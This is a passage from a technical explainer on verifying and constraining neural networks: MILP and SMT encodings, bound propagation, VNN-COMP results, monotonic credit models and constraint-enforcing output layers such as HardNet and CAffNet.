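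Mixed integer linear programming (MILP) provides a way to do so. A MILP solver minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers. Let s be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, and let l and u be the lowest and highest values that s can take in the domain, with l below zero and u above it. Liu and colleagues connect z to s with two inequalities:

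s ≤ u·z and s ≥ l·(1 − z), where z is 0 or 1.

The left inequality rules out z = 0 when s is positive, and the right one rules out z = 1 when s is negative. For the unit with s = x1 + x2 − 1.98, l is −1.98 and u is 0.02. The solver minimises the slope over x1, x2, z2 and z3 together, and returns 0.1.

When s is exactly zero, the inequalities allow both values of z, which can cause a false alarm. In the original credit network with inputs capped at 0.99, s reaches zero only at the corner (0.99, 0.99). The encoding allows z = 1 there, so the solver reports a minimum slope of −2, although no applicant in the capped domain breaks the rule. A verifier avoids this by first checking whether u is zero or less and, if it is, fixing z at 0.

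A rule about the network's output, such as "the score is never negative", also needs a variable y for the output of each ReLU. Liu and colleagues use the inequalities

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·z and y ≤ s − l·(1 − z).

Setting z = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting z = 1 forces y to equal s, exactly as a ReLU does.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) work with a logical formula instead. For each ReLU with input s and output y, the formula requires that either s ≤ 0 and y = 0, or s ≥ 0 and y = s. The solver picks one alternative for each unit and uses linear arithmetic to check whether the choices are compatible. NeuralSAT, one of the competition's tools, combines this kind of search with "conflict-driven clause learning", which records each set of choices found to be impossible so that the solver never tries that combination again.

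A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 possible patterns of on and off units, or about 2 × 10^90, so both kinds of solver have to avoid trying every pattern. Verifiers rule out most of them in bulk by calculating bounds.

### Bound propagation

Interval propagation is the bounding method that requires the least computation. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, layer by layer. It ignores how the values depend on each other, which caused the false alarm of −0.06 for the lowest credit score.

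Linear bound propagation keeps part of the dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines in the inputs. If s can be either negative or positive, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the line that joins its two endpoints:

y ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

For the second unit of the credit network, this gives y ≤ 0.01·(x1 + x2). The score is therefore at least

x1 − 0.03·(x1 + x2) = 0.97·x1 − 0.03·x2,

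which is never less than −0.03. The error is half as large as before, but the bound still doesn't prove that the score is never negative.

This is the basic technique of CROWN, a family of verification methods. For a ReLU that may be on or off, the lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. The bounds are valid for any slopes in that range, so the worst a poor search can do is fail to prove a constraint that holds. The calculations run efficiently on graphics processors, which matters because a verifier may have to repeat them thousands of times.

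### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It discards every case it can prove and splits the others again.

In the credit network, splitting on the second ReLU proves that the score is never negative. If the unit is off, the score is x1, which is at least 0. If it is on, the score is 5.94 − 2·x1 − 3·x2, which is at least 0.94. The verifier could instead split the income range at 0.5. Below 0.5, the unit cannot switch on, so the score is again x1. From 0.5 to 1, even interval propagation gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44 on the score.

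Splitting inputs works best when a network has few of them. PyRAT, another tool in the competition, splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of large ones.

MILP solvers also use branch and bound. They first let each z be any fraction between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier but the answer less accurate. For the network with two subtracted units, this gives a lowest slope of −0.36. The solver then splits on z2. If z2 is 0, the slope is at least 0.1. If z2 is 1, x2 must be at least 0.98, so z3 must be 0 and the slope is 0.1. The slope is positive in both cases, so this one split completes the proof. Liu and colleagues point out that the solver can also stop early, because any lower bound of zero or more proves monotonicity.

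For a ReLU network, this process is complete in principle. Once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, the remaining problem is linear and a solver can solve it exactly. The difficulty is the number of cases the verifier may have to check.

### Training until the proof succeeds

Verification can also tell a developer when to stop training. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a loop:

1. Train the network on the data loss plus λ times a penalty on negative slopes, starting with λ = 1. At each training step, estimate the penalty from 1,024 new random points.
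2. Use a MILP solver to find the lowest slope in the domain, or a lower bound on it.
3. If the result is zero or more, stop. Otherwise multiply λ by 10 and train again.

They found that the ordinary squared penalty always left the minimum slope slightly below zero. The same happens in the credit network, where a larger penalty weight shrinks the violation but never removes it. The violations soon become too small to matter in practice, but a verifier using exact arithmetic would reject the network every time, so the loop would never end.

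The remedy is to add a small positive margin b to the penalty. Liu and colleagues print this penalty as max(b, −s)², where s is the slope, but that is probably a misprint. It is constant once s rises above −b, so it would stop raising the slope before the slope reached zero. The penalty max(0, b − s)² has the intended effect. With b = 0.01 and a weight of 1, it brings the slope in the credit network's triangle to about 0.0099, and the proof succeeds at the first attempt.

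A sound verifier never passes a network that violates the constraint, so repeating the train-and-verify loop does not weaken the final result, whereas repeating random tests would. But the proof applies only to the exact weights that the verifier examined, and any further training invalidates it.

On COMPAS, the data on reoffending, the networks certified by Liu and colleagues' loop reached 68.8 percent accuracy, against 67.3 percent for networks of the same size whose weights were all non-negative. On half a million loans, the two were almost equal, at 65.2 and 65.1 percent. The loop has the advantage of allowing negative weights, as long as their effects never add up to a negative slope. In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotonic input to the output had a negative product of weights.

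Verifying a network with one hidden layer of 100 units took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Deeper networks are much harder to verify, because the slope is then a sum over all the paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the z values of its units, and a MILP cannot contain products of variables. Liu and colleagues could replace each product with a new variable, but three hidden layers of 20 units already have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths. They expect that a solver could not verify such a network within an hour.

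One method divides a deep network into blocks of two layers and proves that each block is monotonic. This is sufficient to prove that the whole network is monotonic, but not necessary. If one block reverses the order of its inputs and the next reverses it back, the network is monotonic, but the method would reject it. To reduce such failures, the method penalises negative slopes in every block during training.

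A verifier can avoid the products by going back to the query about two applicants, which needs only one z per unit in each copy of the network. But the difference between the scores is zero when the applicants are identical, so if the bounds are even slightly loose there, the verifier must split further to complete the proof.

### Certified training

A network can satisfy a constraint by a wide margin and still be hard to verify because the computed bounds on its outputs are loose. Certified training includes these bounds in the loss. For image classifiers, it usually takes a box of slightly altered images around each training image, uses interval propagation to bound the worst result in the box, and trains the network to improve that bound. Unlike a penalty at sampled points, the bound covers every image in the box. It still doesn't certify the finished network, because the weights change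 after the last bound is computed and the network will be used on other images.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used a recent form of certified training on six image classifiers and then tried to verify 10,000 test images for each. The tool was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound, and it had up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results:

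| Images and largest change to each colour value | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct under every change | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
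| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 proof attempts, 2,994 timed out, even though the developers had trained the networks to be easy to verify. The timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing. However, the networks misclassified most of the images that lacked a proof, either in their original form or after a permitted change.

### Mixed-monotone networks

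A more radical approach is to choose a network structure that makes good bounds cheap. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build each network as a difference Φ₊ − Φ₋ of two subnetworks, neither of which can ever decrease. If the inputs lie between a lowest corner p and a highest corner q, the output must lie between

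Φ₊(p) − Φ₋(q) and Φ₊(q) − Φ₋(p).

Computing both limits takes only two runs of the network, however deep it is.

The credit network already has this form, with Φ₊ = ReLU(x1) and Φ₋ = 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.98). On the full square, the limits are 0 − 0.06 = −0.06 and 1 − 0 = 1. The lower limit is the same false alarm that interval propagation gave, and Fingerhut and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods always give the same bounds on their networks. The example also shows that a mixed-monotone network need not be monotonic. The method can certify that an output stays within a range, but not that the score never falls as income rises.

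The bounds improve because the same function can be written as a difference in more than one way. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2, for which one way gives bounds of −2 and 2 and another gives −1 and 1. They add β times the gap between the bounds to the training loss, so that the network learns a split with a narrow gap. They prove that the gap is always at least the function's total variation, which is the sum of all its rises and falls. The total variation in the example is 2, so −1 and 1 are the tightest bounds this method can give, although the function itself stays between 0 and 1.

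On a model of connected water tanks, setting β to 0.01 cut the width of the limits from 1.88 times the sampled output range to almost exactly that range, with no real loss of accuracy. Raising β to 1 lowered R², an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, from 0.9999 to 0.86. On another task, with an eight-layer network, the calculation was 256 times faster than CROWN and gave tighter limits. With two layers, the limits were nearly six times as wide as the sampled range, while an older method's limits were within 8 percent of it. All the tests were regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for classification.

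### Individual fairness

Verifiers can also check whether a protected attribute, such as sex, ever changes a decision. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines a classifier as individually fair if any two people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision. This is a relational property like monotonicity, but it requires the two outputs to be equal rather than ordered.

An ordinary robustness verifier is a poor fit for it. If the developer asks whether any change within the whole domain can alter the decision, the answer will be yes for every useful model, because some applicants get a loan and others don't. An earlier tool, Fairify, gives the correct two-person query to an SMT solver. According to Kim and colleagues, it can certify only networks with up to about 100 units and often reaches its 30-minute limit. They are describing a competitor, but their claim is plausible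 because Fairify encodes every unit exactly.

FairQuant bounds the network's output by propagating one set of intervals for women and another for men, with the same ranges for all other attributes. If the bounds guarantee that both groups get the same decision throughout a region of inputs, it certifies the region. Otherwise, it splits the region and tries again.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for hiring. Applicants have an interview score from 1 to 5, zero to five years of experience, and a recorded sex, so there are 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. The bounds for the whole domain are inconclusive. FairQuant certifies the 12 pairs with scores of 4 or 5 after one split, and the six pairs with a score of 3 after a second. This proves that the network treats at least 60 percent of the pairs equally. The remaining pairs include a real violation, in which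 the network accepts a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects a man with the same score and experience.

FairQuant labels a model "falsified" only if every pair in the domain gets different decisions. If some pairs get equal decisions and others don't, it labels the model "undecided", even if it has found a counterexample. Such a model still violates a rule against unequal treatment. The certified percentage is a sound lower bound on the share of possible inputs that get equal decisions, not the share of actual applicants who do.

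### Neural certificates for control systems

In control engineering, researchers sometimes train a network to serve as part of a proof, such as a Lyapunov function or a barrier function. A Lyapunov function V can show that a system will settle at a target state. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step, so V(F(x)) < V(x), where F(x) is the state that follows x. A barrier function can show that a system stays safe. It marks out a set of states that contains no unsafe ones and that the system can never leave.

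These functions are hard to find by hand for complicated systems, so researchers train networks to approximate them. The trained network is often called a neural certificate, but it certifies nothing until someone has verified that it meets the conditions at every state. Suppose the state is a number between −1 and 1 that shrinks by 3 percent at each step, and training produces

V(x) = |x| − 3·ReLU(|x| − 0.98).

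This V falls at about 99 percent of states. But when the system moves from x = 1 to x = 0.97, V rises from 0.94 to 0.97 when it should fall. V is therefore not a Lyapunov function and proves nothing about the system as a whole. Refuting a neural certificate shows only that the engineer needs a different one, since this system does settle at zero and the simpler function |x| would prove it.

VNN-COMP 2026 included two sets of such problems. In one, each query covered the states of a small drone for which V lies between two given values. Two tools settled all 80 queries, proving 68 and refuting 12, while no other tool proved any. These proofs model the drone with a neural network trained to imitate a drone's equations of motion, so applying them to a real drone would also require an argument about the network's error. The other set contained 12 safety certificates for systems with two to six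 state variables. Three tools settled every case, and half of the certificates were invalid.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition gives the best overall picture of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later, there were 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the queries (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

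Some of the queries were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient search and then tries CROWN's bounds without branching, reported answers to 1,551 queries. It also got 14 answers wrong, and seven other tools made at least one error. These errors are a reason to check certificates separately.

The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original attempts to verify them took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds, three tools settled all 186 queries. They proved that the property holds in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47, so even these much-studied networks violate the property in about a quarter of the queries.

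The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on a selection of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
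| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the type of network and the size of the input region. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The input region was small in some of the VGG-16 queries, which allowed only a single pixel to change. A proof may also cover only part of a system. In a benchmark on chatbot safety, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries, but they concerned a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The proofs did not cover the language model that produced the classifier's inputs, which were numerical summaries of sentences.

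For the lender, the most relevant queries are those about monotonicity. The benchmark on database and video-streaming systems includes some, and α,β-CROWN proved every property in it. The benchmark on aircraft parts includes local monotonicity queries, which allow the inputs to shift by 5 to 20 percent from a given point, and seven tools settled all of the benchmark's queries. A new benchmark contains 50 monotonicity queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Four tools refuted all 50, so the results give little evidence of how hard monotonicity is to prove.

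A typical credit model has tens of inputs, far fewer than an image classifier. If its network is also small, a proof over the whole domain is realistic, though not guaranteed.

### Why no fast method works for every network

Wurm shows that checking monotonicity and checking a form of individual fairness are both co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a network that violates the property always has a short counterexample, but proving that a network has no violation is, in the worst case, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. No known method does that quickly for every formula, and most experts believe that none exists (this is the conjecture that P ≠ NP). If they are right, any method for proving these properties will fail or run slowly on some networks.

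The argument for monotonicity turns a formula into a network. Wurm builds a ReLU network g(z) with outputs between 0 and 1. It is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and it reaches 1 somewhere if the formula has one. Wurm then adds an input t, also between 0 and 1, and defines

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

Where g(z) is zero, M is zero for every t. Where g(z) is a positive number c, M falls from c to 0 as t rises from 0 to c, which breaks monotonicity. So M is monotonic in t exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that could quickly decide monotonicity for every ReLU network could also quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution, which would prove that P = NP.

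This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that a particular credit model will be hard to verify. The competition shows that many networks are not.

Other questions are harder still. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that forces a chosen output whenever it appears in the input. To detect one, a verifier must determine whether any single pattern works on all inputs, and Wurm proves that this problem is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. A proof that covers small errors in the stored weights is also harder, because the unknown weights of successive layers multiply each other, which makes the problem nonlinear even in a network with no ReLUs. In networks with smooth units such as the sigmoid, even checking monotonicity leads to these harder, nonlinear problems. Wurm suggests that this is why existing checkers either avoid such networks or give up completeness.

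Wurm also writes that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, but cites no rule, and Regulation B has no such general requirement.

### Timeouts

A verifier that runs out of time has neither proved the rule nor refuted it. Its bounds still allow a violation in some cases, but it has found no actual counterexample. If the verifier stops before its first split on the network with two subtracted units, it has proved only that the slope is at least −0.36. If it stops at the same stage on the original credit network, it has proved only that the slope is at least −2. It reports "timeout" for both, although the rule is true for the first network and false for the second.

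Timeouts can also make comparisons between models misleading. In Kaulen's tests with changes of up to 2/255, the wide network has a lower proved accuracy than the narrow one, 60.28 against 66.04 percent. A misclassified image is already a counterexample before any change is made, so the timeouts should almost all concern images that the network classifies correctly. If all of those images are safe, the true figure is 74.61 percent for the wide network and 72.62 percent for the narrow one. The results therefore show that the narrow network is easier to verify, but not which network is more robust.

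A developer whose proof times out can allow more time, use a smaller network, or retrain with a larger margin so that looser bounds are enough. Any cases the verifier has already proved remain valid. If it has split the domain by income and proved the rule for every pair of applicants with incomes up to 0.9, the lender has a certificate for that smaller domain. For applicants with incomes above 0.9, the verifier has neither proved the rule nor found a violation.

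## Building the constraint into the model

A verifier's certificate covers one set of weights, so a lender that retrains its model every quarter needs a new proof every quarter, and any attempt to find one may time out. A hard constraint by construction avoids this because the model's structure enforces the rule for every value of its parameters. One proof about the structure therefore covers every retrained version of the model. But the structure may also exclude accurate models that obey the rule.

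### Non-negative weights

The simplest monotonic network has no negative weight on any path from the chosen input, such as income, to the output. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so a higher income can never lower the output. First-layer weights on other inputs can have either sign. The developer can still use ordinary training methods by training an unrestricted number v for each weight that must not be negative and using e^v, which is always positive, as the weight.

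This rule correctly excludes the credit network, which subtracts three times its second unit. It also excludes the version that subtracts only 0.9 times that unit, because −0.9 is a negative weight. Yet that version's score never falls as income rises, since its slope in income is always 1 or 0.1.

Adding more units would not help. The slope of a ReLU never decreases, and combining ReLUs with non-negative weights preserves this, so the slope of the score can never decrease as income rises. In the 0.9 network, the slope drops from 1 to 0.1. The loss of accuracy is tiny here, because the permitted function x1 − 0.009 stays within 0.009 of the network over the whole square. The loss is larger if the right score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. If a function's slope never decreases, its value at 0.5 can't exceed the average of its values at 0 and 1,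 so it must differ from the right score by at least 0.25 somewhere.

The developer still has to check the other parts of the model. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each unit's output, has a trained scale factor that can turn negative and reverse an input's effect along a path. The proof also covers only the inputs the network receives, so it would not have revealed the lender's mistake with the ratio of credit history to adult life, which changes whenever age does.

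### Monotonic models that can level off

One remedy is to add a different kind of unit. The function min(0, z) is a ReLU turned upside down. It never falls as z rises, but its slope decreases. Constrained monotonic networks, which Runje and Shankaranarayana introduced in 2023, mix such units with ordinary ReLUs and with units that level off at both ends. With one unit of each of the first two kinds, the 0.9 network becomes

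ReLU(0.1·x1 − 0.9·x2 + 1.782) + 0.9·min(0, x1 + x2 − 1.98).

This gives the same score as before for every applicant in the square, and every weight on a path from income is now positive.

A min-max network gets the same flexibility without ReLUs. It arranges linear functions in groups, takes the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of these. If every linear function has a non-negative slope in income, so does the result. The 0.9 network needs only two groups of one function each:

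min(x1, 0.1·x1 − 0.9·x2 + 1.782).

With enough groups, a min-max network can approximate any continuous monotonic function. But only one linear function determines the output for a given input, so each training example usually adjusts only that function, which can slow training.

A lattice model stores a score at each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. With two inputs and one grid cell, the slope in income is

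(1 − x2)·(c10 − c00) + x2·(c11 − c01),

where c10 is the score stored at the corner x1 = 1, x2 = 0, and so on. The slope is non-negative throughout the square exactly when c10 ≥ c00 and c11 ≥ c01, so two comparisons cover every applicant. A finer grid lets the score level off. The number of corners grows quickly with the number of inputs, however. One cell has 1,024 corners with ten inputs and more than a million with 20, so developers usually combine many small lattices that each take a few inputs.

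### Gradient-boosted trees

Lenders often use gradient-boosted trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of thresholds and gives each final group, or leaf, a value. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A sum of monotonic trees is monotonic, so constraining each tree is enough.

Suppose the training program considers a split at an income of $50,000 that would give poorer applicants 0.2 and richer ones 0.6. This split follows the rule, and the program would reject it if the two values were reversed. Later splits on other features could still break the rule, for example by giving some of the poorer applicants 0.7. To prevent this, the program caps every leaf on the poorer side at the midpoint, 0.4, and keeps every leaf on the richer side at or above it.

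The widely used libraries XGBoost and LightGBM rely mainly on restrictions of this kind, according to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025). CatBoost, a third library, adjusts the leaf values after each round of boosting.

The guarantee depends on the library doing this correctly, and Sharma and Wehrheim found in tests that LightGBM has not always done so. A lender can check a finished tree by comparing its leaves in pairs. If two leaves can contain applicants who differ only in income, the leaf with the higher incomes must have at least as high a value. A tree with 32 leaves has 496 pairs, so checking 1,000 trees requires about half a million comparisons, which take a computer seconds. If every tree passes, the whole model is monotonic in income.

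The check doesn't cover missing values. The libraries can send an applicant with no recorded income down either branch of a split, and the rule doesn't constrain how that applicant's score compares with others. An applicant with a low income might therefore score higher by leaving the field blank.

### The price of monotonicity

Koklev measured how much these constraints reduced accuracy on five public credit datasets. For each dataset and each of the three libraries, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without, using the same data and range of settings. The constraints applied to features whose effect on the risk of default has a clear direction, such as past payment delays.

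The main measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise). The table gives the relative loss in each, averaged over the three libraries.

| Dataset | Training records | Constrained features | Loss in AUC | Loss in Brier score |
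|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The largest loss in AUC for any pair of models was 2.9 percent, on the Polish data. A loss of that size would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. In ten of the 15 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in AUC excluded zero.

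The 12.9 percent loss on the Polish data is small in absolute terms. Only 4.7 percent of the companies went bankrupt, so predicting a 4.7 percent chance of bankruptcy for every company would already give a Brier score of about 0.045. For any model that beats this baseline, a 12.9 percent loss is at most about 0.006. However, another measure, of how well a model picks out the few companies that go bankrupt, fell by 14 to 16 percent, which matters to a lender that wants to avoid those companies.

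Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce performance on large datasets and reduce it most on smaller ones with many constrained features. This is plausible, but the evidence for the larger reduction comes from one dataset, the Polish data. German Credit is much smaller and had a smaller reduction, though that estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 300 test records. With CatBoost, the constrained model did slightly better on German Credit than the unconstrained one, with a confidence interval from 1.9 percent better to 0.8 percent worse.

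These results make monotonic trees the obvious first choice for a large consumer lender. The trees give a global guarantee with almost no loss of accuracy, and the lender can check them itself.

### Output layers for linear limits

Many rules restrict what a model may output for one input. Suppose a model predicts the probability y1 that a borrower will default and the probability y2 that the borrower will repay early. A loan can't end both ways, so y1 + y2 must not exceed 1, but an ordinary network may well output 0.7 and 0.6.

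HardNet, a method from Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, adds a final layer that corrects such outputs. It handles constraints of the form b_low ≤ A·y ≤ b_high, where y is the list of outputs and each row of the matrix A describes one constraint. Both A and the limits may depend on the input. If the network's raw output is f, the corrected output is

P(f) = f + A⁺·[ReLU(b_low − A·f) − ReLU(A·f − b_high)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(A·Aᵀ)⁻¹.

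For the borrower, A is the single row (1, 1), the upper limit is 1 and there is no lower limit. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A·f = 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, which is 0.3 over the limit.
2. A·Aᵀ = 1 + 1 = 2, so A⁺ = (0.5, 0.5).
3. The layer subtracts 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from each output, which gives (0.55, 0.45).

Multiplying A by A⁺ gives the identity matrix, so A·P(f) equals A·f plus the bracket. Adding the bracket raises any value below its lower limit to that limit, lowers any value above its upper limit to that limit, and leaves the rest unchanged. The constraints therefore hold exactly, apart from rounding, for every input and every set of weights.

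The layer is differentiable almost everywhere, so the developer can train the network with it in place. Min and Azizan also prove that if the raw networks can approximate any continuous function, the corrected ones can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints. The proof assumes that A varies continuously with the input and that the domain is closed and bounded.

In one test of HardNet, networks learned a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and were tested from −2 to 2. HardNet had no constraint violations and a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty for violations. The test favours HardNet because the constraints gave it correct information about the regions without training data.

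In another test, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, constrained by 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet satisfied all the constraints and came within about 1 percent of a conventional solver's result. It took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 1,182 for the solver. Training HardNet took 22 minutes, compared with just over one minute for an ordinary network.

To use HardNet, the developer must check two conditions for every input in the domain. First, some output must satisfy all the constraints at once. Second, the constraint matrix A must have full row rank, meaning no row is a linear combination of the others, so A can't have more rows than the model has outputs.

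Even the borrower example fails the second condition once the developer also requires that y1 and y2 not be negative, because there are then three rows for two outputs. If the developer leaves these requirements out, HardNet corrects a raw output of (1.3, 0.1) to (1.1, −0.1), which respects the limit on the sum but contains a negative probability. A softmax layer over the three possible outcomes (default, early repayment and neither) is a simple alternative here, because its outputs are always positive and add up to 1.

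### More constraints than outputs

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the rank condition. When the raw output breaks a constraint, CAffNet goes through every subset of the constraints that is no larger than the number of outputs. For each subset, it computes a point where those constraints hold with equality. It then discards the points that break any other constraint and outputs the nearest one left.

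The borrower's three constraints give three subsets of one constraint and three of two, so there are six candidate points. For a raw output of (1.3, 0.1), they are (1.1, −0.1), (0, 0.1), (1.3, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The first and third break a constraint. Of the other four, (1, 0) is the nearest to the raw output, so CAffNet outputs that point, which means the borrower is certain to default. This example uses the simplest version of the method. The full version has a second trained network that can move points along the boundary, so training can find a better point than the nearest one.

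Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one point always survives if the constraints are compatible, so the result is as exact as HardNet's. They tested both on optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations:

| Method | Equations violated | Time for 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 0% | 25.7 seconds |
| Network with a penalty | 100% | 0.001 seconds |
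| HardNet | 99.98% | 0.002 seconds |
| CAffNet | 0% | 1.3 seconds |
| CAffNet-Lite, which tries fewer subsets | 0% | 0.7 seconds |

HardNet's violations were small, averaging at most about 0.014 over five runs. They do not contradict its theorem, because the problems do not meet the theorem's rank condition, but they show that a developer who uses the layer without checking that condition can get a model that violates its constraints.

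The number of subsets is CAffNet's main weakness. The test problems have 11 constraints, if each equation counts as two inequalities, and 1,023 subsets. A problem with 30 constraints and ten outputs would have about 53 million subsets for every input. The output can also jump when two points are equally near, which may matter to an engineer using it to steer a machine.

Zhao and colleagues also found that it matters whether the layer is present during training. A simulated robot trained with CAffNet came close to its goal without hitting an obstacle, but when they added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck.

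### Nonlinear constraints, up to a tolerance

For most nonlinear constraints, no formula gives a permitted output in one step. ENFORCE, the method of Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, replaces the constraint with its linear approximation at the current output, moves to the nearest point that satisfies the approximation, and repeats until the violation is below a chosen tolerance. If the constraint is linear in the outputs, one step satisfies it exactly.

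Suppose a network predicts the cosine and sine of an angle, so its outputs must satisfy y1² + y2² = 1. If the raw output is (1, 1), the sum of squares is too large by 1. After one correction step, the output is (0.75, 0.75) and the error is 0.125. After two steps the error is about 0.0035, and after three it is about 0.000003. The error soon becomes negligible, but in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero.

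The guarantee is local, meaning the error shrinks below any tolerance if the raw output starts close enough to a permitted one. A raw output of (0, 0) is not close enough, because the sum of squares has zero slope there and the approximation gives no direction to move in.

The loop also has a maximum number of steps and returns its latest output even if the violation is still too large. The developer can choose whether the program compares the largest or the average violation with the tolerance, and the average can be within the tolerance even when one case is not. A developer who needs the tolerance to hold should use the largest violation and have the program report every case in which the loop ran out of steps.

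In a test with 100,000 points and one nonlinear equation, ENFORCE met a tolerance of one in a million. Its average prediction error was 0.06 percent, less than a fifth of an ordinary network's. Processing 1,000 points took 8 milliseconds, compared with 2 for the ordinary network. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann point out that the extra time doesn't depend on network size, so it would hardly matter for a large network.

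HardNet++, from Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, also works in steps but makes each one slightly too short. If r is the list of violations and J is the matrix of the constraints' slopes, both at the current output, the next output is

y − Jᵀ(J·Jᵀ + εI)⁻¹·r.

The positive number ε keeps the calculation possible even when there are more constraints than outputs. It also means that HardNet++ satisfies even a simple linear limit only after infinitely many steps. For the output (0.7, 0.6) and ε = 0.3, each step leaves 0.3/2.3, or 13 percent, of the excess. The sum goes from 1.3 to about 1.039 and then 1.005, whereas HardNet reaches 1 in one step.

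Goertzen and colleagues prove that the sum of squared violations shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. They assume, among other things, that this sum never has zero slope at a point that still breaks a constraint. The developer has to show that this holds for the constraints at hand, and it can fail in ordinary problems. For instance, if a robot must stay outside a circle, the sum has zero slope at the circle's centre, so the steps would never move a planned position exactly there.

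HardNet++ was tested on planning a robot's path, a problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints. After 500 steps, the equations for the robot's motion still had errors of up to 0.058, compared with 0.209 for a network with a penalty. HardNet++ clearly reduced the errors but did not satisfy the equations exactly.

Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026), in *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, made the method faster by skipping inequalities far from their limits. On a model of a power grid with 835 constraints, the new version took 6.1 milliseconds per case, compared with 34.4 milliseconds for the old version and 11.4 seconds for a conventional solver. It needed 100 steps instead of 500 to reduce violations to a similar level. After only 100 steps, the old version produced plans that looked about 3 percent cheaper than the solver's, but only because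 they broke the constraints.

The faster version processes cases in batches and skips an inequality only if every case in the batch is far from the limit, so the output for one case can depend on the others in its batch. An auditor who reruns a single case may therefore get a slightly different answer from the one the operator used.

A model can satisfy an inequality exactly even with a tolerance. If the limit is 1 and the loop stops only when the violation is below 0.001, the developer can set the limit in the program to 0.999. This doesn't work for equations, because a value on either side of the target violates them.

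### Rules that compare two inputs

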